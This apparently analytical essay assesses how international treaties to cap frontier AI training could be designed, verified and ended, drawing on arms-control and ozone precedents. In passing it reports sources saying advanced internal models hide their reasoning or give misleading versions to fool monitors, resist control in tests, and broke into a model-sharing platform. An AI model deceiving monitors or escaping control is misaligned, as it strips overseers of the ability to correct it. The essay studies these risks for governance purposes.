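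Koremenos is too generous in counting the end of the coffee agreements as a success. Koremenos argues that the price had stabilised, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. But the quotas collapsed in July 1989, and the price of coffee roughly halved over the next few years. The United States had joined largely to keep Latin America on its side in the Cold War, and when it lost interest, the exporters still needed high prices. A fixed term lets the parties adjust to a shift in power, but it also gives the stronger party a convenient time to leave.

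A fixed expiry date can also encourage cheating. If an agreement is certain to end, both states cheat in its last year because neither can punish the other by ending it later. If each expects this, neither has a reason to comply in the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the states never cooperate at all. They can avoid this only if they think renewal is likely enough.

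Suppose the agreement runs for five years at a time, and the parties renew it with probability r if nobody has cheated. With the original payoffs, complying for five years is worth 8.19 points more than having no agreement, after discounting. Counting possible renewals, the extra value W of a new term is

W = 8.19 + 0.9⁵ × r × W.

A state that cheats in the last year gains 2 points but loses the chance of a new term. It therefore complies if 0.9 × r × W is at least 2, which requires a chance of renewal, r, of at least 23%. For a state that gets only 1.5 points a year from the agreement, the chance must be at least 90%. States can therefore have reason to comply with a balanced agreement even when its renewal is much less certain.

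It also matters what happens if the parties do nothing. New START lapsed in February 2026 without either government having to withdraw. An investment treaty with automatic renewal continues unless a party ends it. Automatic renewal gives the parties the same opportunity to renegotiate as an expiry date does, but a government that wants to end the agreement must take responsibility for doing so.

### Changing the terms of the Montreal Protocol

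The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can change its limits without negotiating a new treaty. They first agreed that by the end of the 1990s they would halve their production and use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. As the scientific evidence grew and substitutes improved, they decided in 1990 to eliminate these CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

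They did this through the protocol's adjustment procedure. For chemicals the protocol already covers, the parties can change the amounts and dates by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. The majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others, so neither group can impose terms on the other. An adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice, including any that voted against it, and needs no ratification. A party that cannot accept it has to leave the whole protocol. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

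Two other features gave countries reason to stay. In 1990 the parties created a fund through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals in poorer countries. The poorer countries also had ten more years to meet the first limits. The fund has spent more than $4 billion. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. The protocol also required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them.

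In the repeated game, payments raise the reward for complying and trade measures lower the outside option. A state with a reward of 1.5, an outside option of 1 and a temptation of 5 has a threshold of (5 − 1.5)/(5 − 1) = 0.875. If a payment raises the reward to 2.5 and trade measures reduce the outside option to zero, the threshold falls to (5 − 2.5)/5 = 0.5, provided that a state that cheats loses the payment at once.

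Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and Finke notes that no party has ever withdrawn, although the treaty allows it on a year's notice. Some producers did cheat. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air measurements, that someone was making one of the banned CFCs again, and they later traced much of the new emissions to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the protocol stayed in force.

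Controlling CFCs under the protocol was easier than limiting AI would be. The companies that made CFCs could sell the substitutes, and no country expected to gain military power by continuing to use CFCs. The parties also mostly wanted to tighten the limits. States that limited AI might disagree about whether new evidence called for a tighter limit or a looser one, and a binding majority vote could lead an outvoted major power to withdraw.

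### How a limit on AI might end

Finke examines how an agreement that limits AI development should end, assuming that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute while some weaker countries remain outside the agreement. Finke surveys the Washington Naval Treaty, START, the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None of them sets criteria for declaring that it has achieved its purpose and is no longer needed. They mainly set out how a state can leave while that purpose remains unfulfilled.

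A cap on AI is more likely to need such criteria, because it would delay benefits as well as dangers. Finke compares possible conditions for raising the cap by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave to states and whether they have precedents. An end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it may arrive before AI is safe. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate guide, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence about the safety of the more powerful models that the cap had prevented.

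Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Finke borrows the idea of deferring the hard question from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before they had agreed on any cuts. The AI limit, by contrast, would apply while the research continued.

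This addresses the uncertainty that Koremenos describes, but it has the weakness of a fixed term. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limit to end could spend its last years buying chips, collecting data and designing larger models, then start training on the first permitted day. If extending the limit required everyone's consent, any party that wanted to race could end it by refusing. Finke suggests that an agreed subset of the parties could decide instead.

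### How much notice to require

Under Finke's proposal, a party could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on how quickly a data centre can be built. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a site for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, but one company completed a frontier site in about four. If the outsider built that quickly, a party that gave notice on the day construction began would be free of the limit when the site opened. A party that detected the construction two months late would still be bound for the outsider's first two months of training.

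Four months is fairly short for a treaty but long for AI. It falls at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The research organisation METR measures how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this time was doubling about every 3.6 months, mainly on software tasks. If that pace held, this time would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months.

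| Notice | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | ABM and INF treaties | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | Paris Agreement | 10 times |
| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty | 100 times |

The best public models can now do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If the current trend continues, that would rise to about 58 hours in four months and 86 hours in six. Projections for a year or more are much less reliable because nobody knows how long the trend will last.

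A working limit would slow this growth. METR measured the growth while developers were free to increase their training compute, and part of the improvement comes from larger training runs. Developers also need computing power to test new methods, so a limit that covered experiments would slow research too. A member that had given notice would still have to observe the limit until its notice period ended. Finke expects better data and methods to keep improving models under a fixed cap, but because members' progress would be slower, the table applies more to an outsider that ignores the limit than to them.

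The other members need to know how soon a departing state could pull ahead. If it already had 100,000 suitable chips, it could complete the training run described in the first section about 35 days after its notice period ended. With four months' notice, the others would have roughly five months' warning. They would have less if the state secretly began training during the notice period, so inspections would have to continue until it ended.

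A long notice period would better protect members from one another but leave them exposed to an outsider for longer. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. If an outsider did have a realistic chance, the members could use something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure to raise the limit for all of them at once, instead of withdrawing. That would let them respond to the outsider without giving up their inspections of one another.

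## How frontier AI differs from what earlier agreements governed

Agreements have tended to last when cheating could not bring a permanent advantage, when the parties could adjust the terms, and when they could detect violations in time to respond. It also helped if governments controlled whoever had to comply, and if outsiders could not undo the agreement. Frontier AI meets most of these conditions less well than battleships, missiles or CFCs did. But states may have a reason to cooperate on AI that they lacked with most of those technologies, because an AI system nobody could control might harm the country that built it.

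### Whether a lead would last

The argument that an AI lead could become permanent rests on AI doing AI research. Suppose the leading country is 7 months ahead and its models double the speed of its research, while its rival's research stays at the old speed. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress and the rival 12, so the lead has grown from 7 months to 19. The leader's better models then speed up its research further. Eventually the leader might be able to disable its rival's weapons or data centres and keep its lead permanently.

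This assumes that the rival's research does not speed up too. If the rival reaches every stage seven months after the leader, it gets the same acceleration seven months late, and the lead stays at seven months. But the gap in capability would grow. At the pace METR measured, with task length doubling every 3.6 months, a seven-month lead means that the leader's models can do tasks about four times as long as the rival's can. If the doubling time fell to one month, they could do tasks 128 times as long.

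So far, rivals have caught up within months. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, but Chinese models have followed fairly closely. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found much the same. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are also close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*; Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

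| Source | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese), April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models in early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart | Best open-weight model on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Two open-weight models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), 177 for Amazon Ergo (American) |

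The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat leading American models at front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). A week later, a joint assessment by British and American government testers found it far behind at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

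Leads this short would make cheating unattractive in the earlier incentive model, where successful cheating brought ten points a year until the other side caught up. Cheating would bring 19 points in total with a one-year lead and about 27 with a two-year lead, compared with 30 for complying. The agreement would therefore hold even if a secret programme were certain to succeed, but only if the winner could not use its short lead to gain something lasting.

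Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would not let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block a nuclear attack. He says nobody could test such an operation realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, cut its systems off from networks or deliver its weapons in other ways. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned.

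If Fearon is right, the United States or China could win the race and still be unable to invade the other safely. But the winner might take less drastic action. Karl Mueller, another contributor, notes that a state with AGI might attack its rivals' AI programmes to preserve its advantage, and that sabotage or a cyberattack could be hard to trace.

The short lags may also reflect how much the leaders have let others learn from them. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, an American company that competes with Chinese developers, says those developers have stayed close through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, credits China's habit of publishing models, which helps its companies innovate near the frontier with limited computing power. If Anthropic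 is right, a leader that kept its best models to itself would end much of the copying, and the lag would grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

Computing power also favours the leader. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If AI does the research, a country with seven times the computing power can run many more artificial researchers and test more of their ideas. The record so far suggests that leads are short, but it comes from years when people did most of the research and the strongest models went on sale.

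### Terms that go out of date

McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and put into practice after the first nuclear weapons. At that pace, an AI treaty begun today would enter into force around 2051. Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND collection, assume that AGI could arrive by the early to mid-2030s, and Miles Brundage forecasts AI that can do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

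A treaty's limits have to mean the same thing for as long as it is in force. A warhead that counted towards New START's ceiling in 2011 was about as destructive when the treaty expired in 2026. But the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year, because developers find better methods. Suppose these cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds a year. The training run in the first section used 100,000 chips for 35 days. Three years later, about 3,700 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. A cap on training compute would therefore have to fall by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady.

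Chips are also accumulating quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. Even if a treaty allowed states to use those chips only to run existing models, a state that left could switch them to training. With a million chips instead of 100,000, the same run could in principle take three and a half days. A growing stock of permitted chips therefore shortens the breakout time, even if no state violates the treaty.

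Treaty drafters could limit what models can do rather than how much computing goes into them, but tests go out of date too. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* at all to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A threshold that seemed demanding when negotiators chose it could apply to every new model by the time governments ratified the treaty.

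A durable agreement is still possible. Intelsat's shares followed use, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits by vote. A compute cap could similarly follow a formula based on measured improvements in efficiency. But someone would have to measure those improvements, and developers, who know the most about their own methods, have good reason to keep them secret.

### Capability that outsiders cannot see

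The British Admiralty expected to hear about a new battleship while it was still under construction. An AI model is a file, so satellite photographs cannot show when one is finished. The data centre where it was trained is visible, but as methods improve, the size of a data centre indicates less about the models trained there.

Rivals may now notice AI breakthroughs less easily than Vaynman and Volpe assumed in 2025, when they reasoned that commercial developers gain from publicising them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used one unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved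 for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The lags in the table are between models that developers have released or announced. The American lead may therefore be longer than it appears, although Chinese companies could have unreleased models too. A government that does not know how far behind it is may assume the worst and race harder, or may wrongly believe that it has nothing to fear.

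Even a developer may misjudge its own model. Researchers used to monitor models by having them write out their reasoning, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading version that satisfies the monitors. An inspector who relied on the developer's tests could approve a model that was more capable than it seemed.

Complete secrecy is unlikely, though. Mills could write about the unreleased models because employees talked, and companies that want investors have to show results. A rival would learn from such leaks and disclosures that something important had happened, but probably couldn't tell whether it broke an agreed limit.

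In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about how dangerous this uncertainty is. Kreps thinks a long period of not knowing what rivals can do is more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead. Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, and developers would make it less open if they kept their best models internal.

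### Whether governments can bind the firms

Governments own and guard their nuclear weapons. Private companies build frontier AI, and McNamara notes that the US government has less control over them. It also wants them to stay ahead of foreign rivals, so it is reluctant to restrict them. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control AGI that an American company had developed. If so, they would have reason to doubt an American promise to limit it.

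Earlier agreements worked even where private companies owned the technology. Chemical companies admit international inspectors, and the makers of CFCs stopped producing them. In both cases governments passed national laws and could punish companies that broke them. Governments could do the same with AI developers, but AI is worth far more to its developers than CFCs were to chemical companies.

Some leading firms might welcome limits that also bound their competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", Mills reports. Yet employees at both companies told Mills they feared executives would put profits first. A firm that slowed down alone could lose customers to one that did not, so even sincere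 public support for limits may have no effect until a government enforces them.

According to Mueller, China has more central control over its AI industry than the United States, but it has more firms to watch. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The Chinese government could order them to stop, but no government could recall weights they had already released.

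The chip trade shows how hard such rules can be to enforce. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia despite American export controls, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. China had no reason to help enforce those controls. Under a joint agreement, both governments would, at least in principle, try to stop the same shipments.

### Whether outsiders can catch up

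A country outside an agreement can obtain existing capabilities much more easily than it can develop new ones. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model. According to research that Stewart describes, the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it has for any other transformative technology. In a test by Epoch AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

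Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than frontier AI, partly because each new country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, while a stolen or published AI model is ready to use. The centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan stole saved Pakistan years of work, but it still had to build the enrichment plants.

Developing better AI requires chips. If about 82% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and China, outsiders would be less of a threat to an agreement between the two than China was to the INF Treaty. An agreement that left out either country would be in much more danger.

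A developer short of chips can still come close to the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Yet GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu (now called Z.ai), is only six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists smuggled chips and remote access to foreign hardware among the ways Chinese developers get around their shortage, and a developer in a third country could use the same methods.

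If members of an agreement stopped at a fixed level of AI capability, outsiders seven months behind could catch up in about seven months at their present pace. Overtaking the members might take much longer, because the outsiders would have nobody ahead to copy. The agreement could survive outsiders catching up, provided its members could tell when one was about to overtake them rather than just catching up.

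### A danger to the winner

Unlike a battleship, which did not threaten the navy that owned it, a sufficiently capable AI system might act against its developer's wishes in ways that nobody could stop. The country that won the race would then suffer along with everyone else. Mills' sources say that the strongest internal models are already difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Some think researchers can solve this, while others want companies to stop training new models.

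This danger makes cheating less attractive. In the earlier example, a secret programme could win a permanent prize worth 100 points, failure was worth 10 and complying was worth 30. If winning carries a 30% chance of leaving the winner with nothing, the prize is worth only 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average. The agreement now deters cheating if

70q + 10(1 − q) ≤ 30,

so a state complies as long as its chance of success, q, is no more than 33%, instead of 22%. At a 50% chance of ruin the limit rises to 50%. At 70% the prize is worth no more than complying, and cheating does not pay even if success is certain.

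Suspicion can cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, a 5% chance each year that the rival's secret programme would succeed cut the limit from 22% to 12%. Adding the 30% danger raises the limit to 18%, still below the original 22%. Complying also does not protect a state from a system that its rival loses control of.

The incentive depends on how dangerous each government believes the technology to be. If one government puts the danger at 30% and the other at zero, the limit for the second is still 22%. If each has a 28% chance of success, the worried government would comply and the unworried one would cheat. The worried government can predict this, so it may stop complying too. The agreement holds only if both governments take the danger seriously and each knows that the other does.

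Fear of AI makes an agreement more likely only if governments believe that their own systems could escape control. A government that fears its rival's AI but trusts its own developers to be careful has even more reason to develop advanced AI first. Bessent, for example, argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

It is unclear what either government believes. Both say that people should stay in control of AI, but Trump opposes strong regulation and neither government has accepted a limit. Experts also disagree. McNamara contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist who fears that AI could take over human decision-making, with researchers who see little hard evidence of such a threat. Mueller points out that companies and investors have reason to exaggerate what AGI could do, which may lead governments to expect greater gains from it. A serious accident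 could quickly change the governments' views, although a government might respond by tightening control over its own developers rather than by trusting a rival.

The history of biological weapons shows that shared danger does not always stop a country from breaking an agreement. A contagious germ can spread back to the country that releases it, but the Soviet Union secretly prepared smallpox for use in weapons after promising to give such weapons up. CFCs are a more hopeful case, because countries stopped producing them once they accepted the evidence of harm. But those countries had little to gain by continuing, while a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power has a great deal to gain by continuing to develop it.

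### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Those who find nuclear arms control a useful guide stress that rivals have cooperated before on a technology that could have destroyed them both. McNamara argues that every great power has a basic interest in not endangering humanity's future. He suggests, among other things, graduated reciprocation, a Cold War idea in which one state takes a small step to reduce tension and persistently invites others to match it. He thinks the European Union might be best placed to start, since it cares less about military advantage in AI than the United States, China or Russia do. He also notes that governments can track AI chips somewhat as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

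McNamara also sees limits to the comparison. AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons and has uses throughout society, so states would find it harder to agree on which dangers to address first. Critics he describes go further and consider the analogy a distraction from designing rules that suit AI.

Contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection broadly agree, its editors say, that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe had already argued that military and civilian AI are too alike to inspect safely. They now call this a "dead zone" for arms control and reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. They expect that inspectors would need access to a general-purpose AI model's algorithms, training data and uses. They would rather have leading states and companies agree on ways to make military AI recognisable.

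This objection and their earlier forecast are both weaker against a cap on training compute than against a ban on military AI. But the methods for checking a cap are unproven, so both may turn out to be right. McNamara's comparison between chips and uranium holds only while a dangerous model needs many chips.

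## Proposals for joint control of AI training and deployment

Researchers have drafted treaties and charters for the joint control of frontier AI, some of which set voting shares. The designs differ most in which countries would join. One puts the United States and China in charge of a worldwide halt, another has a group of democracies build advanced AI together, and a third offers advanced chips to countries that accept inspections. A fourth relies on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty.

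### A halt run by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the fullest treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would stop progress towards it until researchers can make it safe, possibly for decades. It sorts training runs by size:

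| Training compute (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Above 10²³, for further training of models older than the treaty | Ban |

The training run described in the first section, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, is 120 times the main limit. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep running these models but could not train them much further.

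The draft agreement would require any set of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to be kept at a declared site under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller hidden set could do only limited training. Ten thousand would pass 10²⁴ in just over a day. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of that size, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could hide that many chips or more. The draft gives states 120 days to declare all sets above the limit, but its timetable allows two years for the smallest of them.

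The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would soon make a limit on computing alone ineffective. The transformer design behind today's language models, for example, cut the operations needed for a given capability about sevenfold. The restrictions would cover work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites and on faster AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI, which would be much harder to detect.

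A council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Each would have a veto, which it could use to weaken enforcement. Short-notice inspections would need the council's consensus, so each country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, three-quarters of the executive council must vote to stop an inspection. Each country could also block tighter limits. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

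Even with equal vetoes, the United States would have less reason to stay in the agreement, because it has better models and far more computing power and so has more to gain from racing. As in the repeated game, the state with the better outside option would be more tempted to cheat under equal terms. The draft offers the United States no compensation for giving up its lead. Scher and colleagues argue that racing risks extinction. If both governments believed this, neither would put much value on its outside option, and equal terms would suit both. However, the researchers say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025.

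Other countries could join but would have no vote, and the council could amend the treaty without their consent. In return they could keep buying AI chips and running existing models, while countries outside the treaty would normally get no chips. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants. Coe and Vaynman describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a similar arrangement, in which two superpowers restrain everyone else, but under this proposal the superpowers would also restrain themselves.

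The draft authorises force as a last resort. If credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was working towards superintelligence, a member could sabotage that state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes also gave Iranian politicians an argument for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

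A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or destroy its large sets of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards. A government that wanted to resume training would have little reason to leave on these terms and would do better to cheat or expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. In a crisis, however, each government might use its switch for fear that the other would do so first. Powell identified this danger wherever striking first brings a large advantage.

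The treaty would be the fourth of six stages. In the first stage, the two leaders would promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. In the second, they would open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. They would not negotiate limits or try out inspections until the third stage. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 covers a small part of the second stage.

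This design assumes that existing models are safe to run, so a delay in starting it is a problem. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence research. They warned that once a model could, inspectors would have to monitor how people used it, which would be more intrusive than monitoring training. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now describe unreleased models as very hard to control, so a halt that began today would probably require inspectors to monitor use.

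### A joint project led by the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that allied countries build AGI together. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat in its early years, when the United States held most of the votes.

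The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are home to essential parts of the chip industry. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half split equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership, and companies would have no votes.

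Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States might be able to meet the two-thirds requirement alone too. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares did not count in votes, the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5%. The only check would then be the consent of five other founders, which the draft treaty in the note's appendix does not require.

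The plan also includes physical checks. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The model weights would be encrypted, and six founders would be needed to unlock them. MacAskill designed these measures for the moment when AGI exists and the United States might try to take over the whole project.

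Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed in the first section, 100,000 chips would take almost ten months to reach that limit. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain a lead big enough to let it slow down at dangerous points.

Among the founders, the arrangement looks balanced at first, despite the unequal votes. The United States would get money, researchers and secure access to its allies' chip industries. The allies would get a share and some say in a technology that might otherwise belong to the United States alone. But this balance depends on the United States continuing to need its allies. It agreed to a smaller future role in Intelsat because it expected its lead to shrink. AGI could instead make the United States stronger, and perhaps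 let it replace its allies' chip industries. The permanent terms would be due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first, so the allies might have to negotiate when they had least to offer. Forethought's earlier study of Intelsat left open whether members could enforce commitments against one that had gained a decisive advantage.

The plan is close to winner-take-all towards China. China could buy shares but could not be a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse. Even if China bought the whole 23%, it would not have the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. If it stayed out but stopped its own frontier training, it could buy restricted access to models and would receive about 1% of the shares, mainly because of its large population. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate China's sovereignty. China might value that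 promise most, but it has a commitment problem, because nobody could enforce it once the project had superintelligence.

China would do much better outside the project than under these terms. Its models are about seven months behind the American ones, and it has nuclear weapons and a growing chip industry. It could not vote the project down, but it could race, steal the weights or attack the data centres. Forethought recognises that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. MacAskill still tentatively considers a coalition of democracies more feasible than a project run by the United Nations and less likely to end in dictatorship.

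### Chips in exchange for inspections

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts the system that governs nuclear energy to AI. Governments would first regulate their own developers, requiring risk assessments and perhaps prior approval for training runs that use more than about 10²⁶ operations. An International AI Agency would turn the national rules into common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards.

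This would give buyers a lasting reason to comply, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country that lost access would fall behind. The supply is also easy to control because many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The companies that matter most are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those five countries could run the agreement on their own.

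Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, because of hostility between China and the United States, fear of spying and Chinese anger over export controls. China could in principle meet the standards later and buy the chips. Belfield admits that other countries may resent the agreement as unequal, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The agreement also would not restrain the rivals of its weaker members, which was probably the nuclear treaty's main benefit for weaker states. Belfield's agency would promote frontier AI as well as make it safer, so the United States could go on training larger models. China would get only chips in return for accepting inspections and, judging by Bessent's account of its few H200 orders, it wants chips less than Belfield assumed.

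If China succeeds in building its own chips, the agreement will lose its leverage. It would then probably end as Intelsat did, with members gradually leaving as they found other suppliers. In 2024 Belfield thought that smuggling was minor and that China would need years, if not decades, to become self-sufficient. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The plan also relied on an American order that required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

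Belfield also proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States leads. He expects the United States to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others, whose main power would be to leave. He thinks a joint project that included China would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that an allied project could reassure China more than a purely American one, because so many partners would find it hard to keep a training run or a surprise attack secret.

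### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will restrain one another even without a treaty. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so states would disable a threatening project before it succeeded. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to do this. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The paper also predicts that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation.

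How well this works depends on how often sabotage succeeds. In the earlier example, cheating for a lasting prize did not pay if the chance of success was 22% or less. Suppose a programme would have an even chance if nobody interfered, and rivals can stop a share s of such programmes. The threat deters it only if

0.5 × (1 − s) ≤ 0.22,

so rivals must be able to stop at least 56% of them.

The state that is behind gains most from this kind of deterrence, because it can hold back the leader without catching up. Each state decides alone what counts as a threat. A state that cannot sabotage a foreign data centre has no say, although it could suffer if a strike led to war. States have not agreed how far a project may go before others attack it, and the strongest models are now often secret. A state might therefore act too late, or attack a project that posed no danger.

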